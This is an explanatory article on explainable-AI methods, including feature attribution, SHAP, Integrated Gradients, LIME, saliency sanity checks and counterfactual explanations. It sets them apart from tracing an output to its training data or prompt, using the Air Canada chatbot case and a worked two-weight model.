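# Explainable AI methods and how they differ from tracing where a model's knowledge came from

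## What can be explained about an output, and what counts as its source

Explainable AI (XAI) methods make the outputs or workings of a machine-learning model understandable to people. Some score the parts of an input by their effect on the output, some look for a small change to the input that would have altered the result, and some follow the computation inside the model. Related work traces the content of an output to its source, which may be the examples that shaped the model, documents supplied by a search step, or facts the model had memorised. The two overlap. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, count both the evidence in the input and the training data among the things an explanation may cite. But the two answer different questions, as a dispute over an airline's chatbot shows.

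### One reply, two questions

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, whose policy ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week and got no refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* agrees on these points.

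Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) open *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* with this case. They shorten the reply to one line, which could lead a reader to think the fare itself was invented. Air Canada did offer bereavement fares, but it did not let passengers claim them after travelling. They conclude that the airline could have checked the reply against its official policy if it had known where the reply came from.

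Anyone looking into the reply could ask which words in Moffatt's question led to it, whether a different wording would have changed it, and where the chatbot got the 90 days. The tribunal didn't need these answers, because it held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an airline spokesperson who said the chatbot was from before generative AI became available, so the reply probably didn't come from a language model of the sort that Brink and colleagues study. If the chatbot used stored replies, as many older ones did, an employee could have looked up the sentence and found out who wrote it. A language model composes new sentences, so there is usually no stored sentence to look up.

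### Models, weights and training

A model, in machine learning, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. Those numbers are its weights, or parameters. Training is the procedure that sets the weights from examples. A model with only two weights is enough to show how this works, and later calculations return to it. It takes an input of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

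There are four training records, each with an input and a target, the score that the model ought to give.

| Record | Input (x₁, x₂) | Target | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| B | (1, 0) | 4 | 3 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| D | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

A and B have the same input and different targets, so no choice of weights can fit both. The method of least squares settles the conflict by choosing the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For these records the sum is

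L = (w₁ − 2)² + (w₁ − 4)² + 2(w₂ − 1)²

The gradient of L is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the error changes as that weight increases slightly. Here the gradient is (4w₁ − 12, 4w₂ − 4). Training by gradient descent starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient. At (0, 0), the gradient is (−12, −4) and the error is 22. Subtracting one tenth of the gradient gives weights of (1.2, 0.4) and an error of 9.2. The next step leads to (1.92, 0.64). The steps shrink as the slopes flatten, and the weights settle at (3, 1), where both slopes are zero. The remaining error is 2, all of it from A and B.

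After training, the model no longer needs the records. For the new input (2, 1), it computes 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.

Gradients are used both to explain outputs and to trace them back to training examples. An explanation can use the slope of the score with respect to the input in place of the weights (here 3 for the first number and 1 for the second). Several tracing methods use slopes with respect to the weights.

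### The places an answer can draw on

A language model is a much larger function of the same general kind. The three that Brink and colleagues test have seven to eight billion weights each. The input is text, which software cuts into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. In the main phase of training, gradient steps adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token in a very large collection of text. Many such collections include Wikipedia.

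What the model picked up in this way is its parametric knowledge, which it can state from its weights when the prompt does not supply it. The prompt is the text the model receives before it begins to answer, including the user's question and, often, instructions from the company that runs the service. The research that Brink and colleagues review suggests that facts are stored in patterns spread over many parts of the network, rather than each in its own weight. A model may also be unable to reproduce the content of a text in its training data. When Brink and colleagues asked their models for a name from a Wikipedia passage without supplying the passage, the models recalled roughly half of the names.

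Contextual knowledge is what a model takes from its prompt. Many services add to the prompt by retrieval, in which a search program picks the passages that best match the question from a collection of documents, such as a company's policy pages, and inserts them before the model runs. The model may still answer from its weights even when the prompt includes retrieved passages.

Tools are another source. A tool is a separate program that the model can call while it works, such as a calculator, a web search or a booking database. The result is added to the prompt as text, so the model processes it like any other context. However, the result comes from outside both the model and the user's message. The same call may also return something different later, so nobody can check what the tool returned without a record of the call.

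Suppose a language model had written the Air Canada reply. The 90 days might have come from other companies' refund rules in its training data, from an outdated policy page that the search program retrieved, or from a database entry about a different kind of refund. The customer would read the same sentence in each case, but the airline would need to supply the correct policy in the prompt in the first case, replace the page in the second, and correct the database in the third.

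The word "source" can also mean two things. Contributive attribution means naming the source that caused an output, while corroborative attribution means naming a source that supports it, whether or not that source caused it. A footnote found after the answer is complete can support the answer very well without having helped produce it. Conversely, an outdated page can cause a reply that the current policy contradicts. The page that Air Canada's chatbot linked to contradicted its reply, so the link offered no corroboration, and whether the page helped produce the reply is unknown. Brink and colleagues use "contributive attribution" more narrowly, for deciding whether the weights or the prompt was the dominant source. That decision doesn't identify which training example or passage was responsible.

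### When one record answered both questions

In the 1970s, the same record could show both why an expert system reached a conclusion and where it got its facts. These systems applied rules that people had written down, and the record listed the rules and facts used. MYCIN, which medical and computer-science researchers at Stanford began in 1972, advised physicians on infections. It asked about the patient and chained its rules together using the answers. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN prints rule 37, which it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly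 suggestive evidence (certainty 0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN shows the larger goal that this conclusion serves, which is to identify the organism.

The command HOW worked in the other direction, from a fact to its origin. When asked about the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN printed another rule, number 27. For the gram stain, it printed "You said so", followed by the number of the question the physician had answered.

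Both commands read from the history tree, which the program built during the consultation. Each node stood for a goal and listed the question asked or the rules tried, noting whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. Today the tree would be called a provenance record, which logs the data and steps behind a result as they occur. The project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, credits the deliberate pairing of steps with facts to a 1973 essay by Gorry, whose group at MIT was building a program on kidney disease. Gorry wanted such programs to identify both the steps of a deduction and the facts behind it, so that an expert could correct either.

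MYCIN could print a rule but could not explain why the rule held, so anyone who wanted a justification had to ask a doctor. The same history calls this gap a lack of "support knowledge". In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey argued that the rules condensed underlying models of disease, and that only those models could justify them. He later regretted labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and wrote that it would have been more accurate to describe them as representations of what three named doctors knew.

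In the two-weight model, multiplying the weights by the inputs completely explains the score of 7, but it doesn't show where the weight of 3 came from. No training record contains a 3. Training produced it by averaging the targets of A and B, and the finished model keeps the average without the records. To trace the weight back to A and B, an investigator needs the training data and some further computation, such as removing a record and fitting the model again. The same is true of a language model, but it has billions of weights and a training collection that the user has usually never seen.

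### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many or all inputs. In the two-weight model, the first number matters more globally, because each unit of it adds 3 to the score and each unit of the second adds 1. For the input (0, 5), however, the second number contributes the entire score of 5. A customer who wants to know why a bank refused their loan is asking for a local explanation, while an auditor who suspects the bank of bias also needs a global one.

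Explanation methods also differ in whether the explanation is built into the system or produced afterwards by a separate procedure. MYCIN's explanations were built in, since the program displayed the actual rule it was using. Most methods for neural networks are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a finished model that wasn't designed to be readable. A post-hoc method relies on its own assumptions and can be wrong about the model even when the model's answer is right.

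Every method has to balance completeness against readability. Mattioli and colleagues point out that the full specification of a model together with its training data might count as a complete explanation, but no person could take it in, and anything short enough to read leaves something out. What to leave out is partly a choice, so two quite different explanations of the same output can both be correct. For the small model, it is true both that "the score was 7 because the first number was 2" and that "the score was 7 because the first weight is 3".

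Some explanations are false but may still be convincing. Faithfulness is how far an explanation matches what the model did, while plausibility is how convincing it sounds to a reader. (Brink and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean an answer's agreement with the documents in its prompt.) Researchers have sometimes tested for plausibility when they should have tested for faithfulness. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, is a well-known method for marking the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. According to Mattioli and colleagues, the paper that introduced it relied mostly on experiments that showed the visual quality of the results. A heat map that covers the dog in a photograph looks right to a person who would also have looked at the dog, but the classifier may have depended on the grass.

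Mattioli and colleagues cite two conditions under which an explanation could give people good grounds for trust: the user understands the model's true reasoning process, and that process agrees with what the user considers acceptable reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation appears to meet the second condition but fails the first. A company can also use such an explanation to make a discriminatory model look fair, which is called fairwashing. Anyone can expose a false explanation of a model with two weights by doing the multiplication, but if the model has eight billion, an evaluator has to experiment, typically by changing part of the input and computing the output again.

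## Scoring the parts of an input

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its effect on the output. A part, or feature, may be a pixel in an image, a word in a text or a column in a bank's table of loan applicants. A positive score usually means the feature pushed the output up, and a negative score usually means it pushed the output down. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by technique: some remove or change features, some use gradients, and others fit a simple model to the complicated one. Two methods can score the same input differently even when neither contains an error.

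### Removing features

Occlusion, the most direct method, hides one part of the input and runs the model again. For an image, a program covers one patch at a time with a grey square and records how much the prediction changes. In the two-weight model, the input (2, 1) gives a score of 7. Setting the first number to 0 lowers the score by 6, and setting only the second to 0 lowers it by 1, so the two numbers are credited with 6 and 1. The same procedure works on text by hiding words or whole passages of a prompt.

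Occlusion handles interacting features poorly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) discusses a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, min(x₁, x₂). For the input (1, 3) the output is 1, and setting either number to 0 lowers the output to 0. Occlusion therefore gives each number a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output.

The Shapley value avoids this double counting. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. A player's Shapley value is their average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players can join. With features as the players, the formula is

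φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S, so the second bracket is what feature i adds to that output. The first bracket is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the min example, if x₁ is added first, it adds nothing because x₂ is still 0, and x₂ then adds 1. In the other order, x₁ adds 1. Each feature's average contribution is 0.5, and the two averages sum to the output, 1.

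Most models cannot run with an input missing, so v(S) needs a definition. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, uses the average output over the values that the absent features might have taken. Lundberg and Lee also showed that, among methods that express an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties together:

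- The scores and the base value add up to the output.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall.

This result doesn't determine how to represent an absent feature, however. The person running the method still has to choose.

The number of sets doubles with each added feature. Seven features make 128 sets, and a computer can go through them all. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a program can only sample some of the sets. Researchers have applied the same formula to training examples, which requires training a new model for each set.

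### Two baselines, two correct answers

A baseline is the reference input against which a method measures a feature's effect. The calculation that gave 6 and 1 used (0, 0). Another common choice is the average of the training inputs, which for records A to D is (0.5, 0.5). For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee multiply each feature's weight by the feature's value minus its average. With this baseline, the first feature scores 3 × (2 − 0.5) = 4.5 and the second scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

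Both pairs of scores are correct. The model outputs 0 at (0, 0), and 6 and 1 add up to the full 7. At (0.5, 0.5) it outputs 2, which is also its average output over the four records, and 4.5 and 0.5 add up to the remaining 5. The zero baseline shows how the output builds up from nothing, while the average baseline shows why this input scores higher than a typical one. A loan applicant who wants to know why other people got a loan needs a comparison with those people, because a comparison with a blank application form would tell them little.

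The choice of baseline can also change which feature scores highest. For the input (0.6, 1), the scores are 1.8 and 1 against the zero baseline, but 0.3 and 0.5 against the average.

Correlated features also complicate the scores. In each of the four training records, one number is 1 and the other is 0, so either number reveals the other. Lundberg and Lee's definition accounts for this correlation, but most practical versions of SHAP assume that features vary independently. Take the input (1, 0), which scores 3 against an average of 2. Assuming independence, the first number gets 1.5 and the second gets −0.5. Without that assumption, learning either number raises the expected score from 2 to 3, and learning the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. The second number's score changes sign, although the model and the input are the same. The version that accounts for correlation measures what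 a feature reveals about the output, so it would give the second number half the credit even if its weight were 0 and the model ignored it. The independent version measures how the model uses the feature.

### Following gradients

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to the slope, or gradient, of the output with respect to that pixel. This takes much less computation than removing features one at a time, because a single pass forward and back through the network yields the slopes for all pixels. The gradient times input method multiplies each slope by the corresponding input value. For the two-weight model, multiplying the gradient (3, 1) by the input (2, 1) gives 6 and 1 again. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the input, which makes the map less speckled.

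A gradient can be zero at a feature that mattered a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a plain gradient gives x no credit for an output that x alone produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

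IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's distance from its baseline value. In the example, x goes from 0 to 2, and the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives x its full credit of 1. In practice, a computer adds up the slopes at 20 to 300 points. The scores always sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

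Integrated Gradients agrees with SHAP under both baselines for the two-weight model because the slopes never change. The two methods disagree for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). Along the whole line from (0, 0), the first number is smaller and alone determines the output, so Integrated Gradients gives it 1 and the second number 0, whereas Shapley values gave each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective, but they prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two features with identical roles and values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), however, such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so Integrated Gradients still depends on assumptions.

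The baseline matters here too. For images, it is usually an all-black picture. A black pixel then matches the baseline, so its score is zero even if it belongs to the black dog that the classifier recognised. Mattioli and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients can explain an input only in relation to a reference point.

### Fitting a simple local model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took another approach with LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME treats the model as a black box, so it needs no gradients. It works in five steps:

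1. Rewrite the input as a list of recognisable parts, each either present or absent. The parts of a text are its words, and the parts of an image are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by switching off parts at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input.
5. Select a limited number of parts and fit a linear model to the outputs, so that errors on nearby copies count for more.

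The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of present and absent parts, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and the user sets the width σ.

Ribeiro and colleagues name two weaknesses of LIME. Patches of pixels cannot explain a classifier that recognises old photographs by their sepia tint, since the tint isn't confined to any one patch. And no straight-line approximation will be faithful if the model curves sharply even close to the input. The random copies also introduce error, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) documents several sources of uncertainty in LIME's fitting.

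LIME's scores also depend on σ. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) there are only four combinations of present and absent parts. If all four count equally, the fitted line gives each number 0.5. As the weights fall off more steeply with distance, each score rises towards 1, which is occlusion's answer. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this regression return exact Shapley values. With M parts, of which k are present, the weight is

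(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

Kernel SHAP is LIME's regression with different weights and no complexity penalty. The weight is infinite when all parts of the input or none are present, so the linear fit has to match the model exactly in those two cases.

| Method | 3x₁ + x₂ at (2, 1), baseline (0, 0) | 3x₁ + x₂ at (2, 1), baseline (0.5, 0.5) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
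| Occlusion | 6 and 1 | 4.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 6 and 1 | 4.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gradient (needs no baseline) | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 and 1 | 4.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| LIME | 6 and 1 | 4.5 and 0.5 | between 0.5 and 1 each |

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a minimal test for saliency maps, which researchers had often judged by how they looked. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map after each step with the original. In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels.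 These networks do no better than chance on new images, so their maps should differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model.

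With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture remains visible in the map. An analyst who looked only at the map could mistake a randomised network for a working one.

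Later work made the test less decisive. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), its outcome depends on the images and the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test, which gave no reason to prefer plain gradients. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of an image classifier built on the transformer, the design that also underlies most language models, and the maps changed considerably when the weights did. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map can still misrepresent how the model uses them.

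### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when people apply several explanation methods to one prediction. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign, but didn't mind if the raw numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. The paper turns these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.

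They then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk ratings from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave feature rankings that ran in opposite directions for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse on text. For a network that sorted news sentences into four topics, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

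Most of the practitioners had no principled way to settle such conflicts. In a separate survey of 25 people, respondents who saw two conflicting explanations chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7%. Some justified their choice by citing the method's theory or publication date, and others picked the explanation that matched their intuition, which favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 respondents (86%) who had met disagreements in their own work relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or had no way to resolve them.

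Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods all approximate the model near the input with a simpler one. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood (which altered inputs count as near) and the loss (how they measure the approximation's errors). For example, a plain gradient uses a vanishingly small neighbourhood, whereas occlusion removes a whole feature. Han and colleagues also prove that no method is the best approximation in every neighbourhood, and they recommend choosing the one that is most faithful in the neighbourhood the user cares about.

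This account explains a pattern in the disagreement study. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs consistently disagreed with each other. The two-weight model shows the same disagreement. For the input (1, 5), the gradient is 3 and 1, so the first feature ranks higher. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives 3 and 5, so the second ranks higher. A small change to the first feature would affect the score more than an equal change to the second, but the second contributed 5 of the 8 points in the score.

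Another response is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement as something a developer can adjust during training. This may be convenient, but it changes the model and doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right.

### What a score can guarantee

Even when the user has a clear question, a score may not answer it. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether scores can answer such questions about small changes. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

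Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 1, the difference between the two outputs. Between those points, the output might rise steadily from 0 to 1, or it might climb to 2 at the halfway point and then fall back to 1. The score is the same in both cases, but a small increase in the feature from 2 would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second.

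According to the general theorem, such pairs exist for every input and every score if the family of models is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, and the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide whether a model's output is rising or falling in a feature. If their rule recognises every falling model with a probability of at least 0.8, its guaranteed probability of recognising a rising model is at most 0.2, which a weighted coin can match.

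The theorem does not apply to linear models, but their scores can still be misread. In the two-weight model with the average baseline, the input (0, 1) gives the first number a score of −1.5, even though increasing that number would raise the output. The minus sign only means that the number is below average. Dividing the score by the number's difference from the average, −0.5, gives the weight of 3.

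A theoretical worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and raised and lowered individual features to see how the outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in nearly all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

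They suggest changing the feature and rerunning the model many times instead. For ten features, and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity of a given size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This takes far more computation than a single set of scores, but it guarantees those error rates.

Recent theoretical work supports similar conclusions. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a local explanation of a complex model reveals nothing definite about it unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable, because equally good models can use the same features differently.

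For example, if the small model has a constant term, weights of (3, 1) with a constant of 0 fit the four training records exactly as well as weights of (0, −2) with a constant of 3. Both versions output 3 for the input (1, 0), but the feature scores, measured from the training average, are 1.5 and −0.5 in the first version and 0 and 1 in the second. Retraining could therefore change which feature scores highest without changing any output on the training records.

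These arguments apply to complex models in general, which would include language models. But the experiments by Adebayo, Krishna, Bilodeau and their colleagues all used simpler models that choose a category or predict a number. A language model's 100-token reply has 100 outputs to explain, and the features behind each one include the tokens the model has just written. The error rates from those experiments therefore can't be assumed to apply to language models.

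### Whether scores help people decide

The evidence on whether explanations help users is mixed. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, people without expertise used LIME to pick the better of two classifiers, and they greatly improved a poor text classifier by using the explanations to rework its features. Those tasks involve judging a model as a whole, which is easier than deciding whether to accept a single output. Krishna and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. Krishna and colleagues' own survey recorded which explanations people preferred but didn't test whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

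*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that experts should verify what an AI system produces instead of relying on after-the-fact explanations. It cites Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems, most of which gave shallow explanations that did little to help users understand the model. The paper extends its argument to today's language models, but the review is weak evidence about them because the systems date from 2019 to 2021. The paper also defines after-the-fact explanations as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, which makes part of its argument true by definition. It accepts that the methods are useful for debugging.

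### Why the model has that weight

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The scores were useful for debugging because they revealed this problem, but they didn't explain what caused it. Ribeiro and colleagues found the reason in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

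LIME found the word but could not have found those percentages, because it only runs the finished model. Similarly, the first number's score of 6 in the two-weight model doesn't show which training data produced it. If the targets of records A and B had been 0 and 6, or 3 and 3, training would have produced the same weight of 3, and every method described here would have returned the same scores.

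## Counterfactuals, similar examples and models built to be readable

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output. Someone refused a loan by a bank's model, for example, usually wants to know what would have got it approved. Feature scores cannot reliably show this, but anyone who can run the model can search for such a change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that people should get a counterfactual explanation with every automated decision, favourable or not. In their example, a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and says that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this to check the bank's data, dispute the decision or plan another application, without knowing how the model works.

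### Searching for the smallest change

Training keeps the records fixed and adjusts the weights. The search that Wachter and colleagues propose keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the original input, x′ is the altered input and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared term penalises an x′ whose output differs from y′, and d penalises one that is far from x. The program finds the best x′ for a given λ, raises λ to increase the penalty for missing y′, and repeats until the output is close enough.

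For the distance, they add up the changes to all the features, each divided by how much that feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of a feature's values from their median. Without division by the MAD, a difference of one pound in income would count as much as a difference of one year in age.

Suppose the two-weight model decides on loans and the bank requires a score of 8. An applicant with the input (2, 1) scores 7. Each unit of the first number adds 3 to the score, so raising it by 1/3 would bring the score to 8. Raising the second number by 1 would do the same. Both numbers have a MAD of 0.5 in the training records, so these changes have distances of 2/3 and 2, and the search picks the change to the first number. With λ = 1, the best altered input scores only 7.67, because raising the score further isn't worth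 the extra distance. With λ = 100, it scores 7.997.

If the distance were measured by adding up squared changes, the best answer would be to raise the first number by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. This also gives 8, but the applicant would have to change two things. Adding up absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

### Changes that are realistic and possible

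Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what changes to these inputs would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the program produced values such as 0.3 for race, which the data codes as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the program gave one student an earlier grade average of −1.6 and another 8.4. Adjusting the distance for how much each feature varies brought the grades back into a normal range.

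So a useful counterfactual has to be plausible, meaning such a person could exist, and actionable, meaning this person could make the change. A developer can enforce both requirements by restricting x′ in the search. In an experiment on diabetes risk, for example, Wachter and colleagues kept every variable within the range of the training data. A developer can also hold a person's age fixed, or change income and occupation together so that the result describes a realistic job.

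Plausibility is harder to enforce for images. The same kind of search can find a change that a person barely notices but that makes a classifier label the picture differently. Researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations and use them to attack classifiers. The altered pictures seem to lie slightly outside the set of real images. Wachter and colleagues thought people could not rely on counterfactuals for images until researchers could describe that set better.

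A counterfactual may be informative even if it proposes a change that nobody can make. For the two black students in the law school example, the final method's counterfactuals raised the exam score and changed race to white, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the network ignores race. The counterfactuals for the three white students didn't change race, although they came from the same network.

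### Several answers, all of them true

In the small model, raising the first number by a and the second by b brings the applicant's score to exactly 8 whenever 3a + b = 1. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation, and each gives a true counterfactual. The distance formula ranks them, but someone has to choose the formula. If the second number varied more than three times as widely as the first, raising only the second would rank first under the same formula. An applicant who cannot change the first number needs the counterfactual that raises only the second, wherever it ranks. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several different counterfactuals, which a program can find by starting the search from different random points.

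The advice may also fail if the bank retrains its model before the applicant returns. If retraining produced the equally good weights of (0, −2) with a constant of 3, the applicant would score 1. Raising the first number would not change the score, and raising the second by 1 would lower it to −1. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Pawelczyk and others, which found that a recommendation based on one model can be invalid for an equally good one.

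Even when the model stays the same, changing its output doesn't necessarily change the outcome it predicts. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. This person might trust you less if you weren't a Capricorn, but that doesn't make Capricorns trustworthy. In the diabetes experiment, the network would have given one woman a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. The network had learned which measurements accompany diabetes, not which ones cause it, so a treatment that moved her insulin to that level might leave her actual risk unchanged. The treatment might also change other measurements that the search held constant.

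Wachter and colleagues accept this limit. Their method treats the features as independent and uses no causal model. They consider this good enough for finding errors in a person's data. They say that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model might help doctors choose a treatment, but that such models are hard to build.

### Similar cases and prototypes

Another way to explain an output is to show training cases that resemble the input. A nearest-neighbour search represents every case as a list of numbers, calculates its distance from the new input and returns the closest few. A doctor could compare a new scan with five earlier ones, for example. The search can use the raw inputs or the model's internal numbers, and this choice may change which cases it returns. A prototype is a typical case that represents a group. For the four training records, the prototypes would be (1, 0), with an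 average target of 3, and (0, 1), with a target of 1.

A similar case illustrates the output but may not have caused it. In the small model, the input (1, 5) scores 8. Records C and D are nearest, at a distance of about 4.1, while A and B are 5 away. If the developer removes C and trains again, D still sets the second weight to 1 and the score stays at 8, so C has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Removing A instead, although it is farther from the input, raises the first weight to 4 and the score to 9.

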